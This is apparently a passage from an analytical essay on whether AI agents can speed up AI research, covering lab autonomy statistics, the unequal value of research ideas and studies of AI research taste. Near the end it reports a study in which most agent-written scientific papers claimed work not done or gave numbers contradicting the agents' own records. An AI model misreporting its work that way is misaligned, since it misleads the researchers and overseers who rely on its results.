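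The two results may differ because less was left to find on the speedrun, which contributors had already worked on for two years, whereas two people had spent a week on the supervision problem. In both tasks, the agents could use a score to check their progress, which helps greatly over a long run. METR has begun to test agents with less guidance. Its latest evaluations, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding.

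### How long laboratories can leave agents alone

The companies' own records show how agents do on real work, where instructions are often vague and nobody has set up a way to score the result. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported on tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't mean that agents completed nearly half of all such tasks alone.

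A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), measures how often agents completed tasks without help. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, and on two-to-four-hour tasks it rose from 23 to 46 percent. The gain is large, but OpenAI cautions that some of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats this caveat. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

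Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A laboratory would otherwise keep an engineer on call all night to monitor runs, so agents' ability to go without sleep is already useful there, even though they can't yet take over the whole research project.

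Anthropic reports a higher figure for Claude, a 76 percent success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, and says its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often. The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and another copy of Claude judged Anthropic's results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic in November also found people still in charge of the research, with AI mostly assisting.

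Agents can still work reliably without supervision only on short tasks. Naam estimates from the companies' data that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. For OpenAI, a projection from benchmark scores gives a task length 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since the people METR timed were new to each task and an insider might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the projection about three times as long as Naam's figure. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests, so it is his estimate rather than OpenAI's measurement.

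Researchers are running more agents at once. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, up from 0.5 in May. The October figure is about 46 hours, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

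Running many agents makes sense if each is likely to fail on a long job. Suppose a researcher is away from 19:00 to 09:00 and an agent works four times as fast as a person, so it could do 56 hours of human work overnight. If the agent's 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, its chance of completing a single 56-hour task is about nine percent with a constant failure rate, or 23 percent with k = 0.6. If the researcher instead leaves seven separate eight-hour tasks, the agent should complete four or five of them. At the 35 percent success rate that OpenAI measured on real work, it would complete two or three, and the researcher would still have to find out which ones had succeeded.

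## How rare are the ideas that advance AI, and does a larger search find them sooner?

Running more agents gives a laboratory more attempts at advancing AI. These should speed up progress a great deal if it comes mostly from improvements that any competent researcher could find. If progress depends instead on a handful of ideas per decade, the value of extra attempts depends on how likely each one is to find such an idea and how many of them duplicate each other.

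### How unequal research results are

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reconstructed thousands of careers in seven disciplines and counted each paper's citations ten years after publication. Only five percent of the scientists had ever written a paper with 200 or more citations, and a fifth had never written one with more than 20. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because a few extreme cases account for much of the total.

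A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire. Most scientists produced their most cited paper within 20 years of starting their careers, but the number of papers they wrote each year fully explained this timing.

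Sinatra and colleagues account for the pattern with a model in which a paper's impact is the scientist's skill, Q, multiplied by the project's potential. Q stays the same throughout a career, and they treat potential as luck. Their estimates imply that a paper gets about 1.6 times as many citations if the scientist's Q is one standard deviation above typical, and about 2.6 times as many if the project is one standard deviation luckier than usual.

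Writing more papers gives a scientist more chances to be lucky, but the gain is modest. The typical scientist in the data wrote about 28 papers. Under the model, writing 56 would raise the impact of the best one by only about 30 percent, while doubling Q would double it. Citations measure the value of ideas imperfectly, because researchers tend to cite what others already cite, so the ideas may be less unequal in value than their citation counts.

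Ideas can also become harder to find as a field matures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that growth per researcher had fallen everywhere they looked. A field may therefore need more and more researchers just to keep advancing at the same rate.

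### The case for a few large changes

The best evidence that AI owes most of its algorithmic progress to a few ideas comes from experiments that remove past improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes they tested saved less than a third of the compute. All of them together improved efficiency less than tenfold, whereas an earlier estimate of the total gain over those years was about 22,000-fold.

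Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as models get larger. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's frontier models. A modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the size of a large 2023 training run.

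| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them in doublings, and the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of those. The change in the second row corrected a rule that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found a better balance.

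These results also cast doubt on the smooth curves in many forecasts. Suppose a laboratory trains larger models every year without changing its Transformer design. Its algorithms would appear to become 63 percent more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they wouldn't improve at all on the laboratory's own earlier design. Some of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from one idea whose benefit grows as spending rises, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas.

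But the factor of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result considerably. The experiments also left out better training data and everything after 2023. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and many small improvements might make up the difference. Even if they did, the Transformer would still account for about 59 percent of the doublings.

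The earlier estimate of the Transformer's contribution was much lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared the published results of 103 Transformers and 127 other models, and estimated that the new design brought a sevenfold gain, or about 20 percent of nine years' progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to the same paper, which would be about 40 percent. A statistical comparison of models that differ in many ways can't easily separate the effect of a better design from that of the larger budgets that came with it, and the 2024 paper notes that its estimate could be too low for this reason. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more convincing, even on small models.

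Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face takes a similar view of science as a whole. In *The Einstein AI model*, he guesses that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year and account for "the lion's share" of a century's progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system. Twenty-five years after its discovery, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf offers no data, and his count may be low because he has in mind discoveries that usually win Nobel Prizes, and there are only a few of those each year.

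### The case for many small ones

In most technologies, many small improvements add up to more than the famous breakthroughs, and AI would be an exception if it differed. As a rough test, if AI research advanced in exceptionally large steps, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields. But in most disciplines, the distribution of citations is nearly the same once we divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. This test is weak because citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of its contribution, and ranks have the same distribution in every field.

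The NanoGPT speedrun is a clearer example. Contributors to the contest made 21 changes to get the first 15-fold reduction in training time, an average gain of about 14 percent each. They altered nearly every part of the model and its software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, mentions that a 9 percent gain came from installing a newer version of a software library.

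The essay also quotes Amodei, who says AI companies regularly find improvements that cut the necessary compute by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by a factor of two, and once in a while by a factor of ten. He estimates that progress is fourfold a year, which would take a laboratory about eight of the small improvements or two of the medium ones. A tenfold improvement would equal 20 months of progress at that rate, well short of the many years that make a discontinuity.

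The writer doubts that such gains accumulate at fourfold a year, since seven years at that rate would make training about 16,000 times as efficient. Apart from the Transformer itself, the writer credits changes to the core learning method with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, and suspects that some of Amodei's improvements only restore efficiency that was lost earlier. For example, a laboratory that buys more chips may use each one less efficiently until its engineers fix the connections between them. This work is valuable, but it leaves the chips no more efficient than they were before the expansion. The writer acknowledges never having trained a large language model.

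Training costs can still fall a long way without a new architecture. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy has since matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Both models are Transformers. The essay splits the 600-fold saving into a factor of six from cheaper hardware, eight from better data, five from better learning methods and 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines. It presents these factors as a plausible guess.

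Anthropic makes the strongest claim for small improvements. It says that years pass between "eureka!" moments such as the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Most of the work in between is incremental, and Anthropic thinks AI can automate much of it.

This is compatible with the figures for the Transformer, because Anthropic is describing how researchers spend their time, while Gundlach and colleagues measured where the gains came from. Researchers could spend nearly every working day on small improvements and still get most of the total gain from one idea. An original idea also doesn't have to produce a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts brought only about a twofold gain, which makes it one of Amodei's medium-sized improvements.

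The gains from small improvements also overlap. If the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had worked independently, they would have made training 21.7 times as efficient as with an LSTM, but together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient. If a thousand agents each find a one percent gain, the combined gain may therefore be much smaller than the product of their results.

### Whether the small improvements need the large ideas

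Much of the small-scale work improves something that a rare idea made possible. Both the speedrun and Karpathy's cheap model start from the Transformer. Excluding the Transformer, the gains in the table multiply to just under tenfold over 11 years. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the Transformer's importance, because without it researchers would have spent those years improving something else. But Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work in which variations on the LSTM, an older design, brought little benefit, so more work on it might not have achieved much.

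Large ideas also depend on small ones. The Transformer relies heavily on attention, which had improved machine translation three years earlier. Other small changes save little compute, but they keep large training runs from failing or make better use of the chips, which helps researchers reach the scale where the Transformer's advantage is greatest. Routinely making models larger can even reveal the next important idea. The essay suggests that the mistake about model size lasted until 2022 partly because it hardly mattered until models were huge, and partly because finding it took many expensive training runs.

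Automating only the incremental work should therefore speed up progress as long as the current design leaves enough small improvements to find. Some of these have a firm limit. For example, software can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity. Nobody has measured how much improvement remains. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, but accepts that further progress might require replacing the Transformer if good research judgement doesn't come from more compute and data.

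### How long a larger team waits

In a simple model of the search for a replacement, each researcher finds major ideas at an average rate of m per year. If N researchers search independently, together they find an average of Nm per year, so the average wait for the next one is 1/(Nm) years.

Ball imagined a laboratory with 200 people looking for new approaches. If one person would need 1,000 years on average to find a major idea, m is 0.001 and the laboratory would wait five years for one. With 2,000 researchers the wait would be six months, and with 20,000 it would be 18 days.

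These are averages, and the actual wait varies widely. The chance that N researchers find nothing in t years is e^(−Nmt). The original 200 have an 18 percent chance of success in their first year and a 14 percent chance of finding nothing in ten years. A laboratory that automates its research and has a breakthrough six months later may simply have been lucky.

Working longer or faster raises m. Working around the clock, at 3.7 times the usual hours, would cut the five years to 16 months. Working ordinary hours at 30 times human speed would cut them to two months. These figures hold only if the search consists entirely of thinking, because an experiment doesn't finish sooner when the researcher thinks faster.

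The model also assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. If m fell to an eighteenth of its starting value, as research productivity in computer chips did, a staff 100 times larger would shorten the original wait by a factor of only 5.6. If an AI can't have the necessary idea, its m is zero, and running more copies of it won't help.

### The best of many attempts

A laboratory may also want to know how good its best idea is likely to be. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for ideas as a series of random draws in which only the best matters, because a company can discard the others. The best draw improves with more draws, higher average quality or more variation in quality.

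How much the extra draws help depends on how common extreme values are. The table compares three standard distributions. In a normal distribution, like that of adult height, extreme values are very rare. They are more common in an exponential distribution and much more common in a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model wealth.

| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 10,000 |
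|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 standard deviations above average | 3.9 standard deviations above average |
| Exponential | 5.2 times the average | 9.8 times the average |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 8.9 times the average | 89 times the average |

For the exponential distribution, the expected best of n draws is the average multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n. Each additional draw adds less than the one before, and making ten times as many draws always adds about 2.3 times the average. For the Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value is inversely proportional to the square of that value. An idea ten times as good is therefore 100 times as rare, and 100 times as many draws raise the expected best tenfold.

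The distributions differ even more if the laboratory needs an idea above some fixed level. With normal draws, about one idea in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above average, but only one in 3.5 million is more than five above, so raising the required level from four to five takes 110 times as many attempts. With Pareto draws, doubling the required level takes only four times as many.

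Nobody knows which distribution fits ideas for improving AI. Sinatra and colleagues estimated how much luck varies between scientific projects, and their estimate lies between the exponential and Pareto cases. With that spread, the best of 10,000 draws would be three to four times as good as the best of 100. Advances in AI also look unequal in size, but the record contains only one change as large as the Transformer, far too few to estimate how common such changes are.

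### Copies that think alike

The numbers in the table are for independent draws, but copies of one model share the same training and therefore any blind spots. The correlation between draws measures this effect. At zero, the ideas are unrelated in quality, and at one, they are all equally good or equally bad.

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the correlation between ideas is 0.5. Half the variance in quality then comes from a part that all the copies share, and half from a part unique to each idea. Choosing the best idea improves only the unique part, so the expected best's lead over the average is multiplied by the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. For 10,000 ideas, that lead falls from 3.9 standard deviations to about 2.7, which fewer than 200 independent ideas would match. At a correlation of 0.9, 10,000 ideas would do no better than five or six independent ones.

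Experiments show that AI-generated ideas resemble one another, although most of the evidence comes from outside AI research. Terwiesch and colleagues asked people and language models for new products that students could buy for less than $50. The models' ideas scored higher on average than people's but were more alike. The researchers found the same lack of variety in data from three other studies of AI creativity.

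They also found ways to reduce the problem. Ideas were more varied when the researchers used newer models, combined ideas from different companies' models, or wrote prompts that assigned the model a random persona or design constraint. As the researchers increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered more of the range of possible products. This coverage came close to that of people's ideas, though the models rarely reached some areas that people had explored.

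Ideas with similar wording won't necessarily succeed or fail together, so these experiments don't give a correlation for the calculation above. But if the correlation among copies of a single model is 0.5, using several models could recover much of the loss. If ten unrelated models each contributed 1,000 ideas, the best idea would be expected to fall about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for 10,000 ideas from one model. Models from different companies wouldn't be fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text. Human researchers aren't fully independent either, because they read the same papers and follow the same fashions.

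### What it costs to sort the ideas

A laboratory benefits from its best idea only if it can tell which one that is. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with AI models, already produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

Testing even one idea can take many attempts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. The system gets up to 12 iterations to make an idea run without errors, then up to 50 more to beat the original method. In each iteration, a coding agent rewrites the program and the computer runs the experiment. At those limits, testing 10,000 ideas could take up to 620,000 iterations, not counting the follow-up experiments that show why an idea worked.

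Repeated attempts can also make a mediocre idea look good. If an agent keeps rewriting a program until it beats the original, the winning version may have scored higher only because of a lucky detail. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having AI systems write many programs for the same idea. The programs sorted the rows of data tables into categories, and their accuracy typically varied by about one percentage point.

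With the more flexible of two AI systems, the programs that scored best during selection beat the standard method by about 1.5 points. On new data, they beat it by 0.8 points. When the system wrote new programs for the same ideas, those beat it by only 0.35. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the choice of program and data, not from the idea. But the difference between the chosen programs and the new ones was tiny on most tasks, and a few tasks accounted for most of the average difference. Writing five programs for each idea instead of one didn't clearly help the system choose better ideas.

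Noisy tests reduce the value of a large search, much as similarity among the ideas does. If the random error in a test is as large as the true variation among 10,000 independent, normally distributed ideas, the top-scoring idea will on average be 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 3.9 under a perfect test. If the ideas also have a correlation of 0.5, the advantage drops to about 1.6, which a laboratory could match with 11 independent ideas and a perfect test.

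An error of one percentage point matters much less if the best idea is ten times as good as the others. But its advantage has to show up in a test small enough for the laboratory to run. The Transformer would probably have passed a test on small models, where it already did much better than the LSTM. The better balance of model size and training text made almost no difference at the scales where researchers had first studied the question. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that tested 10,000 ideas only on small models would discard these, however many agents it had searching.

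## Can AI systems produce important research ideas?

More attempts help a laboratory only if its automated researchers can come up with the idea it needs. That requires picking a problem worth solving, thinking of an approach, designing experiments that test it and reading the results correctly. AI systems might be good at some of these and bad at others. The most careful measurements so far cover experiments on problems that people had already chosen.

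### Experiments on a problem somebody else chose

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models against 24 human experts on eight new problems in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers, but they describe one they left out of the test. The researcher gets about five billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model, whose design is fixed. The score is how well the trained model predicts good text in each language, and Zulu, with 12 million tokens, counts as much as Chinese, with 1.47 billion. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share. Later experiments might filter out spam or change the order of the documents.

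The person or model being tested writes no code, but describes each experiment to a coding agent, which runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The agent is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the result. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject first, then designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

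Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by the compute it saves. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match the expert's 40-hour score, though the range from nine to 35 hours is plausible. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

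The multiplier has risen about 85-fold since GPT-4. It doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores, regardless of how much compute the model used, did not accelerate in this way and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both trends can hold because research on a fixed problem usually gets harder as it goes on. Suppose the score rises by the same amount each time the hours double, starting from the first hour. Forty hours then contain about 5.3 doublings. A researcher who is twice as efficient gets one more doubling out of the same 40 hours, which raises the score by only about 19 percent. The saving in compute matters more to a laboratory short of chips, while the final score is a more useful guide for one that needs a result better than anyone has achieved. Forecasts that build on TasteVal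 use the faster trend.

Newer models also make better use of long runs. Only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43 percent of runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.1. More than half of Fable 5.1's runs still gained nothing from the last quarter of the computing budget.

The experts remained better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it rarely stopped an experiment because the idea looked bad. In a search through thousands of ideas, these habits would lead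 it to accept many results that were due to chance.

Part of this skill is knowing what an experiment will show before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the earlier results from the same attempts, then asked them to predict the scores. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. More thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

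### What happens without a score

Researchers rarely have a fast and reliable score for their work. To see how much the models relied on one, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems. The models were told that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and they no longer had the data to check their progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5.

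Four problems are too few to establish how large the drops are, and neither was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score, so the comparison is unfair to the models. Without the score, both models made up their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and the results often predicted the real score badly. Building a good measure of progress is part of research taste, and the newer model seems better at it.

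### No inventions, from models or from people

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part. An "invented" one contains a part that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, and neither was any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

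But none of the experts' submissions was classed as invented either. Of the total, 72 percent were composed, 20 percent tuned and eight percent modified. The problems evidently rewarded skilful combination of known methods, and 40 hours on one chip leaves little time or computing power for anything more ambitious. The experts invented nothing to reach the standard used to judge the models, so a model can pass the test without showing that it could have thought of the Transformer.

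We would also expect to find no inventions if they were very rare. If one submission in a thousand contained an invention, a random sample of 540 would more likely than not contain none. Adding the other 1,600 experiments would reduce the chance of finding none to about 12 percent. The result is therefore good evidence that these models don't routinely invent new methods, but weak evidence about whether they ever could.

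TasteVal's most important limit is that it supplies the problems, so it doesn't test the ability to pick interesting ones, which it includes in its definition of research taste. The problems typically give feedback in under ten minutes, which is unusually fast, and need only one chip, whereas laboratories run much larger experiments in parallel. Eight problems is also a small sample, because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one to the next. The evidence that models now design experiments about as well as good researchers is fairly strong for work of this kind, but it doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on.

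### Ideas that look good on paper

Testing where ideas come from is harder because nobody knows in advance which ideas are good. One method is to ask experts to judge them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 49 researchers each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models (wording their instructions). A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the prose wouldn't reveal the source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible.

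A follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random, without saying where it came from. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers on the results. Other experts then reviewed the 24 projects based on AI ideas and the 19 based on human ideas.

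| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. If we count each idea once, the AI ideas' larger drop in scores is statistically significant, but the human ideas' lead afterwards isn't. That lead becomes significant on most measures if we treat all 181 reviews as separate evidence, but the four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent.

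Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the experiment can't show how good current models' ideas are. Its findings about judging ideas are less dated. On most measures, an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly related, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to excite reviewers less once someone had tried them. A laboratory that chose among thousands of untested proposals by how promising they sounded would select partly for persuasive writing.

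### What the field went on to do

Another approach is to compare AI proposals with the work researchers later publish. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026. As a standard, they measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals' resemblance to those papers reached about 26 percent of that level in the literature cited and 18 percent in the ideas.

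The agents came closer to human papers in the problems they chose than in the solutions they proposed. In machine learning systems research, for example, one of the older models matched the problem of up to 12 percent of the human papers but the research plan of only about two percent. Some gap is natural, because plans are more specific than problems, and human papers also differ from one another more in their plans. But for another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the drop from problems to plans was much steeper than among human papers.

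Zhong and colleagues compared human and AI solutions to a problem with mixture-of-experts models, which slow down when they have to fetch a part of the network that isn't in fast memory. In a 2026 paper, human researchers retrained the component that chooses the parts so that it would favour those used recently. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and added software to predict which parts it would need next. That proposal wasn't foolish, and another AI proposal did arrive at the human solution. But in both of the problems that Zhong and colleagues examined this way, the proposal that missed the human approach added machinery around an unchanged model.

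When the researchers generated 3.8 to 17 times as many proposals, the matches rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. This is what we would expect if the copies share blind spots.

Resemblance to human work is an odd measure of taste, though, because a model that proposed the successor to the Transformer a year early would match nobody. The measure doesn't track ability very well either. Llama 4 Scout, a weak model from early 2025, matched the most human ideas but received the worst ratings from reviewers. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 experienced reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. The reviewers rated the unmatched AI proposals lowest, which suggests that these were mostly not overlooked opportunities. On a scale from 0 to 100, their expected success averaged 47, compared with 54 for AI proposals that matched a human paper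 and about 71 for the human papers overall.

The reviewers could partly tell which work came from AI. They labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the human papers. None of the six models was among the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A third, more basic problem is that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with, as Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. They describe a team that wanted to generate text from tables using only a few hundred examples. The team began with a network that either copied a word from the table or wrote one of its own. The first results showed that the network learned to copy from very few examples but didn't learn to write, so the team kept the copying half and replaced the other half with a pretrained language model.

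The agents in IdeaTaste worked only from the literature and couldn't run experiments that might have changed their ideas. People had often tested and fixed their own ideas before the two sets were compared. The gap in concrete approaches may therefore come partly from a lack of experiments rather than a lack of taste, and current models do well at experiments.

### Good questions and good methods in economics

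In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tried to assess ideas separately from execution in 912 economics papers written entirely by AI systems and 41 human papers from two leading journals. Li reduced each paper to a paragraph of 120 to 150 words that gave the question and the strategy but no results. Two language models trained on past publication decisions then estimated how likely each idea was to be exceptional. The estimates averaged 16.5 percent for the AI papers and 47.1 percent for the human ones. A third model graded how well each paper carried out its idea, and the AI papers averaged 3.84 out of five, compared with 4.38 for the human ones.

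Li attributes about 71 percent of the total gap to the ideas. We get the same share by measuring each gap in standard deviations and adding them, so it depends on how sharply each grading method separates the papers. Since language models did all the grading, the exact split deserves little weight. The direction is more believable because three quarters of the AI papers used the same method, difference-in-differences, compared with only a quarter of the human papers. This method compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in one it didn't.

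This narrowness may come from the software as much as from the models, because the software searched for policy changes, which suit that method. The human papers had also been accepted by two journals that reject most submissions, while nobody had selected the AI papers. Seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. The other 905 wouldn't matter much if an inexpensive test could identify those seven.

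### Whole projects

AI systems might do worse when they have to combine these skills than when they use each one separately. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Opus 4.8 on the main questions of two AI papers that people had finished but not yet made public, so no model could look up the answers. The first question was how to describe and control the characters that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would grade submissions to NeurIPS, a leading conference.

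The graders rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six. One grader, David Africa, wrote that the "experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

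They failed when tests of those hypotheses gave bad results. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small samples, some hand-picked or artificial, and gave them up too soon. In the project on tables, the agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the desired kind could exist. The agent studying characters had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. Neither started over, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

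Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, which puts it close to the best expert. It was therefore about as good as a strong researcher when it could see from a score which experiments had worked. But it produced papers that experts rejected when it had to work out for itself whether an idea was wrong or the test was too weak. The comparison isn't exact, because the problems and software differed, but it is consistent with the drop in the multiplier when the score was hidden.

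The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, they surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and the median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion, but it found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data.

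Newer models have not solved the problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems came from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists supplied the direction and stated openly what a successful paper would have to show. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. In 114 of them, the agent had claimed work it hadn't done, reported numbers that contradicted its own records or broken another rule of honest reporting.

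The honesty check was strict, and a paper that failed one item failed the whole check. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra did the grading, which may have favoured the papers that GPT-6 Astra had written. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four. No other model passed on any paper. Kirgis and colleagues had found almost the opposite fault in their agents, which reported failure scrupulously but gave up on good ideas too easily. With either fault, someone has to check the work before a laboratory can build on it.

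Letting the agent choose the question as well doesn't seem to help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that picks its own question and works on it through to a revised paper. AI reviewers rated the system's five papers as good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. The kind of research the system produced varied with the one or two sentences people had written to describe the area.

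### What Anthropic found in its own research

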